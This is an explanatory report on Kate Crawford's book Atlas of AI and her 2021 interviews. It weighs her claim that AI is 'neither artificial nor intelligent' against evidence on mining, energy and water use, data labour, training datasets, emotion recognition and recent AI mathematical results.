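# Zoë Corbyn's 2021 Observer interview with Kate Crawford on Atlas of AI

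## The interview, the book and the claim

Kate Crawford is an Australian researcher who studies the social and political effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Her book *Atlas of AI* (Yale University Press, 2021) traces the minerals, energy, human labour and data that go into AI systems and examines who gains power from them. On 6 June 2021 the Observer, then the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, published an interview with Crawford by the science journalist Zoë Corbyn. The headline on the Guardian's website was "Microsoft's Kate Crawford: 'AI is neither artificial nor intelligent'". Within weeks, *The brain is a computer is a brain* (Baria and Cross, 2021), an essay by two neuroscientists on the habit of comparing brains to computers, quoted Crawford's phrase from the interview but took nothing else from it.

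The text of the interview was not available for this report, so Corbyn's questions and Crawford's answers cannot be reported here. Crawford's views are taken from the book, its reviews and other interviews she gave.

### Corbyn, Crawford and Microsoft

Corbyn is a freelancer who writes about science, technology and higher education, regularly for the Guardian and the Observer. According to *Zoe Corbyn*, a profile on the longevity website Live Forever Club, she comes from Perth in Western Australia, where she took a chemistry degree at Murdoch University before a master's in science communication at Imperial College London. She reported for Research Fortnight and later covered science policy for Times Higher Education, then went freelance in May 2010 when she moved from London to San Francisco.

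Crawford made electronic music before she was known for writing about AI, and some of her best-known research is displayed in museums. In 2017 she and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social consequences of AI. By 2021 she was a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research's New York laboratory, a research professor at the University of Southern California's Annenberg school, and visiting chair for AI and justice at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Her Microsoft Research staff page lists all three posts.

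Of these three employers, the Guardian's headline mentions only Microsoft. This makes the claim sound like a confession from inside the industry, which is partly right, because Crawford works for a company that sells AI. But her job there is to study AI's history, politics, labour and environmental impact, and she counts Microsoft among the firms she worries about, so her claim is not the company's position. In *Kate Crawford, Atlas of AI*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet that Ethan Zuckerman recorded with her in 2020, she said that four or five companies own the computing infrastructure on which everyone else's AI depends. Her examples included Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and those of Amazon, Google and Alibaba.

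### From one Amazon Echo to a book

The book grew out of a drawing Crawford made with Vladan Joler, an artist who maps information systems. They met in 2016 at an event about voice assistants and tried to sketch everything that makes an Amazon Echo work. The Echo is a small cylinder that answers spoken questions. Crawford told Zuckerman that they began on a small piece of paper with the device's components, how it sends a voice to a data centre, and how software there works out a reply. When they asked where the components came from, they needed more paper, and at one point they had ten giant sheets. They traced the chips back to smelters and mines, and forward through container shipping to the dumps in Ghana and Pakistan where dead electronics end up.

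*Anatomy of an AI System*, a large map with an accompanying essay by Crawford and Joler, took two years of research. Share Lab and the AI Now Institute published it, and the V&A's record dates its appearance online to September 2018. It follows a single Echo through its whole life cycle and charts the planetary resources, human labour and data that the device uses. In 2019 the project received the Beazley Design of the Year award, and both the V&A in London and the Museum of Modern Art in New York now hold it in their permanent collections.

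*Atlas of AI* applies the same approach to the whole industry. Crawford describes what she found at each stage as extraction, meaning the taking of minerals, energy, labour and data from places and people to build AI systems. She has said that the book took five years to write. That must include her work on the Echo project, which began in 2016, because she told Zuckerman in 2020 that the manuscript was complete.

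The chapters roughly follow AI's supply chain from the ground up. "Earth" covers mines and energy, and "Labor" covers warehouses and online piecework. "Data" covers the gathering of training data, the examples a machine-learning system learns from. "Classification" is about sorting people and things into fixed categories, and "Affect" is about emotion recognition, software that vendors say can read feelings from faces. "State" covers intelligence agencies and the military. A conclusion called "Power" draws the chapters together, and a coda, "Space", covers the rocket companies of Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk. On her website, Crawford sums up the book's thesis by saying that the networks behind AI damage the environment, entrench inequality and push societies towards undemocratic government.

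Sources disagree on whether the book came out in April or May 2021. De Gruyter, which distributes the e-book, dates it to 6 April 2021, and the podcast also announced the book for April. The May dates are for the printed edition and come largely from British sources. Ben Evans, reviewing the book for the Society for Computers and Law, gives May 2021. The bookshop Mr B's Emporium lists the £20 hardback under 4 May, and other listings have 25 May. The book probably came out in April, and the hardback reached British shops in May. That would also explain why the Observer ran its interview two months after the e-book came out, since this was no more than about five weeks after the British release.

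### The wording on page 8

The headline phrase appears on page 8 of the book, in the introduction, where Crawford explains both adjectives. The web page *AI Is Neither Artificial nor Intelligent* (2022) reproduces the passage. Crawford describes AI as "embodied and material" rather than artificial, made from "natural resources, fuel, human labor, infrastructures, logistics, histories, and classifications". She disputes "intelligent" on the grounds that AI systems are not "autonomous, rational, or able to discern anything" without heavy training on large datasets or predefined rules and rewards.

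These are two separate claims. One could accept either and reject the other, and the evidence that bears on them is quite different.

In claiming that AI is material, Crawford uses "artificial" in an unusual way. In ordinary English a thing is artificial if people made it, and by that standard a computer built out of lithium and human labour is clearly artificial. Crawford doesn't dispute this, but she rejects the picture of AI as weightless software that exists in "the cloud" and takes nothing from the earth. (Baria and Cross read the word in another sense, as in "artificial flavours", which shoppers take to be fake and a bit inferior.) Understood as Crawford means it, the claim is less startling than it looks in a headline, because few people, if pressed, would maintain that data centres use no resources. The interesting disagreement is over how large the burdens are and who bears them,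 and that calls for figures and cases.

On intelligence, by contrast, the six-word headline version is stronger than the explanation. Read literally, the sentence on page 8 concerns what AI systems can do without training or built-in rules, so it is compatible with trained systems discerning a great deal. The headline version omits that condition. At least one early reader seems to have felt that it needed softening. The New Yorker's short notice of the book, which the Mr B's listing reprints, describes Crawford as arguing that AI is "neither artificial nor particularly intelligent". The New Yorker added "particularly", which changes the claim from a denial that AI is intelligent to a statement about how intelligent it is.

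### Karen Hao's interview, April 2021

Crawford had already used the phrase with Zuckerman in 2020, as the conclusion she had reached after following the minerals, the labour and the data. On 23 April 2021, six weeks before the Observer piece, MIT Technology Review published an interview by its reporter Karen Hao in which Crawford discussed each adjective in turn.

Hao introduces the book through Clever Hans, a German horse that became famous at the start of the twentieth century for doing sums with its hoof. Investigators found that Hans was picking up the right answer from the posture and breathing of the people who questioned him. AI researchers tell the story as a warning that a system may be less clever than its test results suggest. Crawford uses it to criticise how people define intelligence. She writes in the book that Hans was performing "remarkable feats of interspecies communication",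 which the people around him did not count as intelligence. This fits a little awkwardly with the headline claim, because if she thinks people define intelligence too narrowly to include Hans, she needs to explain which definition AI fails to meet.

Hao first asked why Crawford had chosen this project and what it meant to her. Crawford answered that most books on AI were about narrow technical achievements or "the great men of AI", and had left the public with an idea of AI as objective and neutral. Her example was the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which in her summary presents AI as agents that choose the best possible action. She had wanted to show how AI gets made "in the broadest sense", which led her to describe it as "neither artificial nor intelligent".

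Crawford disputed both words in "artificial intelligence". She called AI "the opposite of artificial" because it comes from the Earth's crust, from human labour, and from everything that people say and photograph every day. She said a "great original sin in the field" was the assumption that computers are somehow like human brains and that, with enough child-like training, they will grow into "supernatural beings". In her account, the industry actually has "statistical analysis at scale", with all the faults of the data that people feed into it.

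That argument differs from both the one on page 8 and the one Crawford had given Zuckerman. In the podcast she explained the phrase by saying that AI has "profound skews" in how it interprets the world. The book argues that AI lacks intelligence because it depends on training and rules, and she told Hao that AI is statistics and nothing like a brain. Her case for calling AI material hardly changes over the same period. The three arguments about intelligence are independent, and none of them shows that AI is not intelligent. People with skewed views are still intelligent, and people also need long training. The point about brains may well be right, but it doesn't answer the textbook she had just criticised. If intelligence means choosing good actions, as in her summary of Russell and Norvig, it doesn't matter whether the thing that chooses resembles a brain. Hao did not press her on any of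 this. The published questions, which the magazine edited for length, are friendly and open.

Hao then asked whether this way of seeing AI had been obvious from the start. Crawford said it had not, and named the Echo map as a turning point. She said that someone who has traced a device from mine to dump moves away from "very narrow accounts" of fairness and ethics, and starts to talk about lasting changes to the planet and unequal labour. Hao also asked why nearly every chapter begins with Crawford physically somewhere, looking around. Crawford replied that debates about machine learning tend to take place in abstract "nowheres", and that leaving places out is itself a political choice. The title reflects the same interest in place, since an atlas lets a reader look at a continent and then at one city, and Crawford wanted that change of scale.

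The last part of the conversation is about AI ethics, a field Crawford had helped to create and was now criticising. She told Hao that five years earlier she was still trying to get across the basic idea that data and AI are not neutral. By 2021 AI ethics had become its own discipline, but she said terms like "ethics" and "AI for good" had lost "any actual meaning" and led into "cul-de-sac conversations". She hoped the book would get people to look at "who's running the levers of these systems", which meant talking less about ethical principles and more about power.

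Her reason was that too few people get a say in fixing things. For a decade, she argued, the technology industry had treated every problem as one for engineers. People had lately begun to accept that lawmakers had a part to play as well, but Crawford thought this was still too narrow. She had told Zuckerman more sharply that the question to ask is how to make the world more just, and that starting from how to make AI better concedes too much because it keeps technology at the centre.

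Hao asked how to get away from the ethics framing in practice. Crawford said she wanted to bring in civil society groups, campaigners on climate, labour rights and data protection, and the communities that AI systems affect. She did not say what authority they should have or how they would get it, which is a real gap, given that she compared the industry's concentration to that of the early railways in the same interview. She also said that shoppers cannot solve the problem by picking "the more ethical tech brand off the shelf", because people have to act on it collectively.

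## Not artificial: evidence from mines, data centres and workplaces

To support her argument that AI is material, Crawford visits places it depends on. In the first chapter of *Atlas of AI*, she drives from San Francisco over the Sierra Nevada to Silver Peak, a Nevada mining town of about 125 people in Clayton Valley, on the edge of a huge underground lake of lithium brine. She describes what she finds there, then uses other people's research and reporting to connect it to places further along the supply chain.

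At least one review credits Crawford with more travel than the text does. Jansen and Pooley, in *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*, write that she "literally travels the world" and list Indonesia, Malaysia, China and Mongolia among her stops. In the chapter, she is present only in California, Nevada and Utah. She draws on writers such as Tim Maughan and Kate Hodal to describe the lake of toxic mud at Baotou in Inner Mongolia and the Indonesian divers who suck tin ore off the seabed, and she gives no sign of having been to either place. There is nothing wrong with relying on other writers, but the chapter has less first-hand evidence than its style suggests.

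### From the brine ponds to the dump

At Silver Peak, the only working lithium mine in the United States when Crawford wrote, pumps bring up brine, which sits in open green ponds until the water evaporates. The lithium goes into rechargeable batteries, and she lists phones, laptops, home assistants and data centres' backup power among their uses. The rest of the hardware needs other minerals, some of them dirtier to produce. She cites a Chinese industry estimate that refining one ton of rare earth elements leaves 75,000 litres of acidic water and a ton of radioactive residue. Servers need electricity to run and water to keep them cool. When equipment wears out or goes out of date (she quotes an industry figure of 4.7 years for the average smartphone), much of it ends up in the dumps in Ghana and Pakistan that she and Joler had already put on their Echo map. AI infrastructure alone could produce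 up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, according to UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a summary of a report from the United Nations University's water institute.

The chain Crawford describes is a composite, because she never follows a particular batch of lithium along this route. Doing so would be very hard for anyone. She reports that Intel needed more than four years to get a basic understanding of its own supply chain, which has over 16,000 suppliers. She says her aim is to connect such systems, not to make them transparent.

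Crawford's visit to the mine at Silver Peak shows that AI's hardware draws on a finite resource, and it shows who lives beside the mine. By the most optimistic estimate, the mine will last forty years. Crawford expects Silver Peak to end up like Blair, a gold town a short walk away that lasted about twelve years and was almost deserted by 1918.

A visit cannot show how much of the lithium is for AI, but the book's numbers suggest that very little was. A smartphone battery contains about three-tenths of an ounce of lithium. Crawford puts the figure for a Tesla Model S at about 138 pounds, as much as some 7,400 phones. She also cites an estimate that Tesla alone used half of the world's lithium hydroxide. She calls Silver Peak a place where "the stuff of AI is made", but these figures suggest that most of its lithium goes into electric cars.

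The connection between AI and lithium has become closer since 2021. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the power an AI data centre draws can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. Storage, including lithium-ion batteries, is becoming essential for smoothing out those swings, and the IEA thinks data centres could hold 20 to 25 gigawatts of it by 2030. These figures don't show how much of the world's lithium AI uses, but a trip to Clayton Valley would be somewhat better evidence of AI's dependence on lithium today than it was in 2021.

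### How much electricity and water

Crawford complained in the book that companies keep their energy figures secret. In a later interview with the magazine Renewable Matter, she said it was "still too soon to have detailed figures" for generative AI, but quite a few are now available.

The UN University researchers estimate that data centres used 448 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 448 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025, more than Saudi Arabia. AI accounted for about a fifth of that, or roughly 90 TWh, according to Tech Wire Asia's (2026) report on the same study. The IEA's total for 2025 is slightly higher, at 485 TWh, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The agency reports that data centres' consumption rose 17% in a year, and that consumption at AI-focused data centres rose 50%. Together, these figures suggest that AI used roughly 0.3% of the world's electricity.

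The two bodies' forecasts for 2030 nearly agree, at 945 and 950 TWh, or about 3% of world demand. The UN University team expects AI's share of that total to reach 40%, which the Mail & Guardian calculates as 378 TWh. That would be a fourfold rise in five years and a little over 1% of the world's electricity.

These are large amounts, but smaller than some of the forecasts Crawford relied on. She quotes a Swedish team's prediction that data centres' electricity demand would grow about fifteenfold by 2030. The IEA now expects it to double between 2025 and 2030, after years of slow growth before that. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) cites a *Science* paper that found data centres' energy use had risen only 6% since 2010 while their computing capacity rose 550%.

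World totals can also hide where the burden falls, which is what Crawford cares about most. Data centres used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, UNRIC notes, more than all the country's urban households, and the grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028. The burden on Ireland is clear, but the 21% figure doesn't show how much of that electricity was used for AI.

Water use is harder to establish. Crawford's example is the National Security Agency's huge data centre at Bluffdale in drought-prone Utah, which she could not enter and viewed from a hillside. Her only figure, 1.7 million gallons a day, is an estimate that local journalists tried to confirm and the agency initially refused to discuss. The site, which opened in 2013, stores intelligence data, and she doesn't show how much of its work is AI.

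The UN University team puts the global water footprint of data centres in 2025 at 4.5 trillion litres, or about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour. This includes the water used to generate their electricity as well as the water used for cooling, though Tech Wire Asia describes it as water that data centres consumed. If AI's share of the water matches its share of the electricity, AI accounted for about 0.9 trillion litres.

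### Energy per query

The best measurement of a single query comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the power used by the machines that serve the company's Gemini assistant, including idle machines kept in reserve, and by cooling. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of energy (less than nine seconds of television) and 0.26 millilitres of water (about five drops). If they had counted mainly the active chips, as earlier studies tended to, they would have arrived at 0.10 watt-hours.

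They left out the training of the models, the external network and the user's own device. Their water figure covers only cooling at the data centre. At the UN University team's rate of 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, the same prompt would use about 2.4 millilitres, nine times as much. The median also doesn't reflect heavy users, whose long prompts may account for much of the total. The company was also measuring itself, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given a similar energy figure for ChatGPT (0.34 watt-hours, without giving a method).

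Low energy use per query doesn't settle the argument, because chat is a poor guide to AI's total consumption. UNRIC puts ChatGPT at 2.5 billion prompts a day and 383 GWh a year, less than half a percent of the roughly 90 TWh that AI used in 2025. The same summary attributes 80 to 90% of AI's energy use to inference, meaning the running of finished models. Unless the estimates are inconsistent, much more energy-intensive uses than ordinary chat must account for the difference. The IEA points to video generation, reasoning and agents that carry out long tasks, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. It says efficiency per task has been improving at least tenfold a year, while people keep finding more demanding tasks.

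### The 2019 training estimate

Crawford relies on the best-known early figure for AI's emissions. On page 42 she writes that Emma Strubell's team at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found in 2019 that running a single language model produced more than 660,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars over their lifetimes. The original figure was 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes, according to *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of research on machine-learning emissions. It covered training combined with neural architecture search, in which software tries many network designs to find a good one, which is very different from running a single model.

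The estimate was also far too high. The search had taken place at Google, where most of Patterson and colleagues worked. They recalculated its emissions using the actual hardware and data centre, and got 3.2 tonnes. Strubell's team had assumed that the search tested full-size models, but the engineers had used a small stand-in task to save time and money. This mistake made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. Because Google's chips and buildings were more efficient than average, the emissions estimate was 88 times too high. Crawford had told readers that the estimate was, if anything, optimistic, though she could hardly have known about the correction, which appeared in April 2021, the month her e-book came out.

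The worry remained after the correction. In the same paper, Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice Strubell's mistaken figure. GPT-3 appeared within about a year of that figure's publication.

Another number in the chapter looks like a slip. Crawford says that Victorian cable-makers wiped out a Southeast Asian tree for its latex, and that one ton of latex took 900,000 trunks. But she also says that a mature tree yielded eleven ounces, which works out to about 3,000 trees per ton. The larger figure is roughly right for the 250 tons in the first transatlantic cable. The disaster was real either way, but the book's quantities are worth checking before repeating them.

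### Warehouses and piecework

Crawford repeats the headline phrase on page 69, in her chapter on labour. She says that instead of artificial intelligence, we should speak of the work of miners, assembly-line workers, outsourced programmers, online pieceworkers and unpaid users.

The main site she visits in that chapter is an Amazon fulfilment centre in Robbinsville, New Jersey, with fourteen miles of conveyor belts. Orange robots carry the shelves to workers, who pick out the goods by hand because robots can't yet handle their odd shapes. Shifts last ten hours, with fifteen minutes of permitted time off task and an unpaid half-hour meal break. Many of the workers she met wore knee braces, elbow bandages or wrist guards. When she remarked on this, her Amazon guide pointed to the vending machines stocked with painkillers.

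Company publicity would leave out that detail, which is a good reason to visit in person. Crawford then spoke to Abdi Muse, who runs an organisation for East African workers in Minneapolis. He told her that Amazon would negotiate over many things but never over "the rate", the number of items a worker must process in a given time. Workers who missed the rate three times lost their jobs.

All this is evidence about how software manages people, not about what AI is made of, since Amazon's pickers don't build AI systems. Crawford partly concedes this when she says she is interested in how employers treat humans like robots. She also describes the trend as a return to the factory discipline of the 1890s, and acknowledges the role of Frederick Taylor and Henry Ford, with their stopwatches. So AI may make the pressure worse, but fast delivery and old-fashioned management would produce some of it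 anyway. Bandages seen on a tour don't show how much each cause contributes, and she gives no injury rates to compare with those at other warehouses.

Mechanical Turk is much closer to her point. Amazon built this online marketplace after its software failed to spot duplicate product pages and its engineers hired people to do it instead. Businesses now use it to hire workers, who compete for tiny tasks such as tagging images. It is named after an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden inside, and Jeff Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". Crawford cites a survey of 3,500 such workers in 75 countries by the UN's International Labour Organization. It found that a substantial number earned less than their local minimum wage.

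She puts this next to cases like x.ai, a start-up whose scheduling assistant "Amy" depended on contractors who checked and rewrote its emails, sometimes in fourteen-hour shifts. The two seem to merit separate treatment. When a person secretly does the job, the product is partly fake, and we learn little from it about AI that works. Data work, in which people label the examples a system learns from, better supports "not artificial" because that labour goes into the system itself.

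### Two recent studies of data work

Julian Posada, a Yale researcher, interviewed 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, and analysed web traffic and the instructions that tell workers how to label data. In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026), an extract from a book, he concludes that data production for AI depends on existing inequalities within and between countries.

The extract follows María and Rogelio, an administrative technician and a computer science teacher, who had gone back to Venezuela with their family after losing their livelihoods in Colombia during the pandemic. Their 13-year-old son was the first to sign up with Hive, a labelling platform, and marked cars, signs and roads on an old school computer until he had earned 18 cents. Soon the whole family was labelling. Their best day, in December 2020, brought in $20. By the summer of 2021 they no longer earned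 the $5 a week on Hive that they needed to withdraw any money.

Thirty-eight interviews cannot give an average wage, and the family's story took place during a pandemic and an economic collapse. The family also told Posada they were grateful for the income while it lasted. But unlike the lithium, this work can be attributed almost entirely to AI, because labelling road scenes for a machine has hardly any other purpose.

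Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) describes an interactive map by Cunyan Ma, an undergraduate there, that links 13 labelling companies to 141 corporate customers and to work sites in 31 countries. Ma combined existing databases with an original list of the companies' delivery centres, using the centres as a proxy for workers' locations, so the map would probably miss a family labelling at home. Ma says the map is not comprehensive, and set out to illustrate "AI colonialism" rather than to test whether the term fits. The map is good evidence that the trade is international, but it provides no evidence about typical pay.

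### The objection that everything is material

Bread, cement and violins depend on natural resources and human labour, just as AI does. If that is enough to make AI "not artificial", then nothing is artificial, and the claim doesn't distinguish AI from anything else. Crawford's own comparisons strengthen this objection. She likens lithium mining to the Gold Rush and warehouse software to Ford's stopwatch, so by her account the AI industry is doing what industries have always done.

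She would probably reply that nobody thinks of cement as weightless. The term "artificial intelligence", she writes, "may invoke ideas of algorithms, data, and cloud architectures", and many forms of work are "shrouded in the term". Her conclusion contrasts DeepMind's diagram of how its program AlphaGo Zero learned the game of Go, which shows no machines, workers or carbon footprint, with the blueprint of a Google data centre in Oregon, which shows sewer pipes and high-voltage lines. Describing AI as abstract, she says, "distances it from the energy, labor, and capital needed to produce it". Jansen and Pooley similarly read her as a critic of the mystique around the term.

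This is a reasonable answer, but it turns a claim about AI into a claim about what people believe about AI. Crawford's evidence for that belief is only suggestive. She points to metaphors such as "the cloud" and the glowing brains that come up in an image search. Kaveh Madani, who led the UN University study, agrees with her, saying in remarks carried by Zawya that public debate "still often treats AI as software". Yet the IEA reports that communities are pushing back against data centres and that surveys increasingly find people worried about AI's effect on the environment, so the electricity, at least, is no longer well hidden. Data work is still well hidden, and Ma says that companies keep the chain opaque on purpose and that the workers often don't know who their colleagues are.

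## Not intelligent: evidence from training data and from what AI can do

Crawford begins her case against the word "intelligent" with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. His trainer, the retired mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, had already tried and failed to educate cats and bears, according to *Atlas der KI*, the German edition of her book. By 1904 Hans was internationally famous and could apparently work out which number leaves three when you subtract nine. He was taking cues from his questioners, and MIT Technology Review notes that he lost his abilities if they stood too far away.

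Crawford thinks people should have counted this as intelligence. But if Hans counts as intelligent because he had a skill nobody thought to test, then a program that reaches its answers in an unexpected way might count too.

AI systems have relied on the wrong cues too. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) describes image-recognition systems that pick up on the backgrounds of photographs. The paper also reproduces a well-known example in which a change too small for people to see made a system label a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. These cases are some of the best evidence in Crawford's work that a system can give right answers without understanding the image.

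Crawford blames the founders of the field for encouraging people to think AI is intelligent. In 1961 John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued at MIT that there was no real division between tasks for humans and tasks for computers, and that some would just take longer to formalise. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus objected in writing and compared researchers like McCarthy to alchemists. Crawford told Renewable Matter that the field would have been better off with Herbert Simon's name for it, "complex information processing". But McCarthy's claim was a prediction about tasks, so later results could test it.

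### Statistics and enchantment

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. One of its moves was so strange that a Wired reporter wrote of machines "capable of moments of genius". Crawford's explanation, which she calls far simpler, is that game programs play millions of games, analyse the results statistically and then play millions more, so they find moves that people haven't.

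That explains how such a program becomes good, but not what makes a particular move good or how the program finds it. Campolo and Crawford say that AlphaGo analysed "every possible move", but Go has far too many possible continuations for any computer to check them all. AlphaGo's neural networks helped it pick out the few worth examining, which we would call judgement in a human player.

Campolo, a historian of technology, and Crawford coined the term "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents AI as magical yet able to predict with certainty. Both advertisers and experts talk this way. Campolo and Crawford quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in 2018 that deep learning was, to a large extent, "still a kind of magic".

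Campolo and Crawford's main example of the danger is a 2018 paper by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford. Wang and Kosinski took photographs from a dating site, used a neural network to turn each face into 4,096 scores, and fitted a statistical model to predict sexual orientation. The model was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. All the faces were white. Wang and Kosinski couldn't say why the model worked, but suggested the result was consistent with a disputed theory about hormones before birth. Campolo and Crawford object that accuracy had taken the place of explanation and distracted from whether anyone should be judging sexuality from faces.

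I find the objection persuasive as a warning about power, but it doesn't show that AI is unintelligent.

Campolo and Crawford themselves say that enchanted determinism takes hold when systems succeed. The concept is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is just statistics. If experts can't fully explain why deep learning works so well, then "statistical analysis at scale" can't be a full explanation either.

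### Labels for people

Most of Crawford's documentary evidence comes from training data, mainly ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs that appeared in 2009. Its makers took their labels from the nouns in WordNet, a machine-readable dictionary. In their 2019 essay *Excavating AI*, Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen counted 2,833 categories of person, one more than the book gives. Some were jobs or hobbies. Others depended on things a photograph can't show, such as whether someone was a "debtor", or an assistant professor rather than an associate professor. Many were insults. ImageNet labelled a picture of a child in sunglasses "failure, loser" and one of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane "snob".

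ImageNet's makers collected pictures from search engines without asking the people in them, and paid online workers to sort the images at about fifty a minute. IBM similarly took a million photographs from Flickr for a dataset meant to make face recognition fairer. Microsoft, Crawford's employer, also gathered about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, including critics of surveillance such as Shoshana Zuboff, and withdrew them in 2019.

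These documents are strong evidence of how people built the datasets, but weaker evidence of what AI systems then did. The annual competition that made ImageNet famous left out the person categories. To show how a model would apply these labels, Crawford and Paglen had to train one on them. It became ImageNet Roulette, an app that labelled the photographs people uploaded. They acknowledge that its offensive results were "by design". The ImageNet team later asked twelve graduate students to flag unsafe categories, and removed 1,593 categories.

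Amazon's hiring experiment is better evidence because recruiters used the system. From 2014, Amazon's engineers trained it on ten years of employees' résumés, most of them from men. It marked down graduates of women's colleges and any résumé that included the word "women". Removing the explicit references to gender didn't fix the bias, because the system had also learned to favour verbs more common in men's applications, such as "executed" and "captured".

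Crawford thinks that calling this "bias" understates the problem, because it implies that better data would fix it. She compares the problem to the work of Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century American who filled human skulls with lead shot to measure their volume and ranked races by the results. She says that Morton made errors and left out inconvenient samples, but that his far greater mistake was to think skulls could rank people at all, which more accurate measurements wouldn't have corrected. Similarly, deleting the insults from ImageNet leaves the assumption that a photograph can show what kind of person someone is.

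This is a good argument that AI systems aren't neutral, but it doesn't show that they aren't intelligent. Nobody would conclude that Morton had no intelligence, though he was prejudiced and, on Crawford's account, badly wrong. A clever student with a bigoted textbook may learn the bigotry quickly. Amazon's system learned a pattern in its training data so thoroughly that engineers couldn't remove it.

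The labels do show one real limitation of image classifiers like ImageNet Roulette, which could only choose from the labels they had. A person asked to find the kleptomaniacs in a pile of holiday photographs can object that it can't be done. Today's chatbots can object too, so the limitation doesn't apply to all AI.

### Emotion recognition and the JAFFE photographs

Emotion recognition also depends on the assumption that faces reveal feelings. Crawford connects it with the work of Paul Ekman, an American psychologist who argued that people everywhere recognise certain basic facial expressions. She calls the science "deeply contested". If a face doesn't reliably show what someone feels, neither a machine nor a person can read the feeling from the face alone, however intelligent they are.

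Crawford and Paglen's example was JAFFE, a set of about 200 photographs in which ten Japanese women pose seven expressions. They wrote that its purpose was to help machines recognise emotions, and that it assumed a fixed link between a woman's expression and her true feelings. Michael Lyons of Ritsumeikan University, who created the set with two colleagues, disputes both points in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020). He says they designed the pictures in 1996 to study how people perceive expressions, and always described them as posed. Other researchers later turned the set into training data, at first with his help.

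Lyons also defends Ekman, who he says proposed six universal expressions but never claimed that there were only six emotions. He considers Ekman's work contested but not discredited, and cites a survey in which most emotion researchers accepted some of its main claims. Ekman ran that survey himself, though with the cooperation of an opponent. Lyons has an interest in the dispute, but he is well placed to know what his own photographs were for. He is also deeply sceptical of claims that machines can read minds from faces, so his criticism is not a defence of emotion recognition.

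Lyons's complaint about consent is more serious. Crawford and Paglen exhibited JAFFE at the Fondazione Prada in Milan from September 2019, and again at a Prada fashion event in Paris in January 2020. The women photographed for JAFFE had agreed only to non-commercial scientific research. Lyons found that Getty Images was selling a photograph in which one of them, by then a university dean, was recognisable. Crawford and Paglen had criticised ImageNet's makers for using people's pictures without their knowledge, but did much the same with JAFFE.

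Crawford had said in an interview that anyone who recognised their own face in the exhibition could have it removed, and the Fondazione Prada told Lyons that the use counted as non-commercial scientific research. Lyons answers, reasonably, that consent has to come first. In *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist*, Lyons (2021) says that neither Crawford nor Paglen ever addressed his concerns. He reports that in September 2021 Paglen publicly called him a harasser and a phrenologist, and accused him of trying to shut down his publications. This is only Lyons's side.

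The journal *AI & Society* published the essay in June 2021, the same month as the Observer interview. Lyons complained, and the publisher investigated. According to Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021), the editor removed a figure "due to copyright and consent concerns", along with the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose. The essay's website still had that sentence in 2026.

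European law has since moved some way towards Crawford's view of emotion recognition. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings the technology is generally legal, but Biometric Update's *EU publishes Digital Omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain* lists it among the uses that can count as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk assessment. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

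### Three readings of "not intelligent"

Whether AI is "not intelligent" depends on what the phrase means. Sometimes Crawford means that AI is unlike human intelligence, which she described to Renewable Matter as "embodied" and "relational". This reading makes the best sense of Clever Hans, who had a body and paid close attention to the people around him. Page 8 of the book also calls AI "embodied", but there the word means made of physical things. On this reading of "not intelligent", the claim is probably true, but almost nothing that AI achieves could count against it, and we learn very little from it about what AI can do.

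At other times she means that AI is only statistics. This is a fair rough description of the method, but the word "only" needs an argument, since one could equally say that a brain is only cells exchanging chemical and electrical signals. The claim is relevant to intelligence only if it implies a limit, for example that a statistical system can only rearrange what people have already worked out, which was reasonable to expect in 2021.

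The claim that AI is not intelligent is much harder to believe now. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). No training set contained a proof, because nobody had found one. Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude overtook him towards the end. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

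AI produced another result with less human help. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, and many results in computer science relied on it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) how OpenAI's AI refuted it that month with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) gave a separate refutation, based on an algorithm. A Claude model found the core of that algorithm with no human input.

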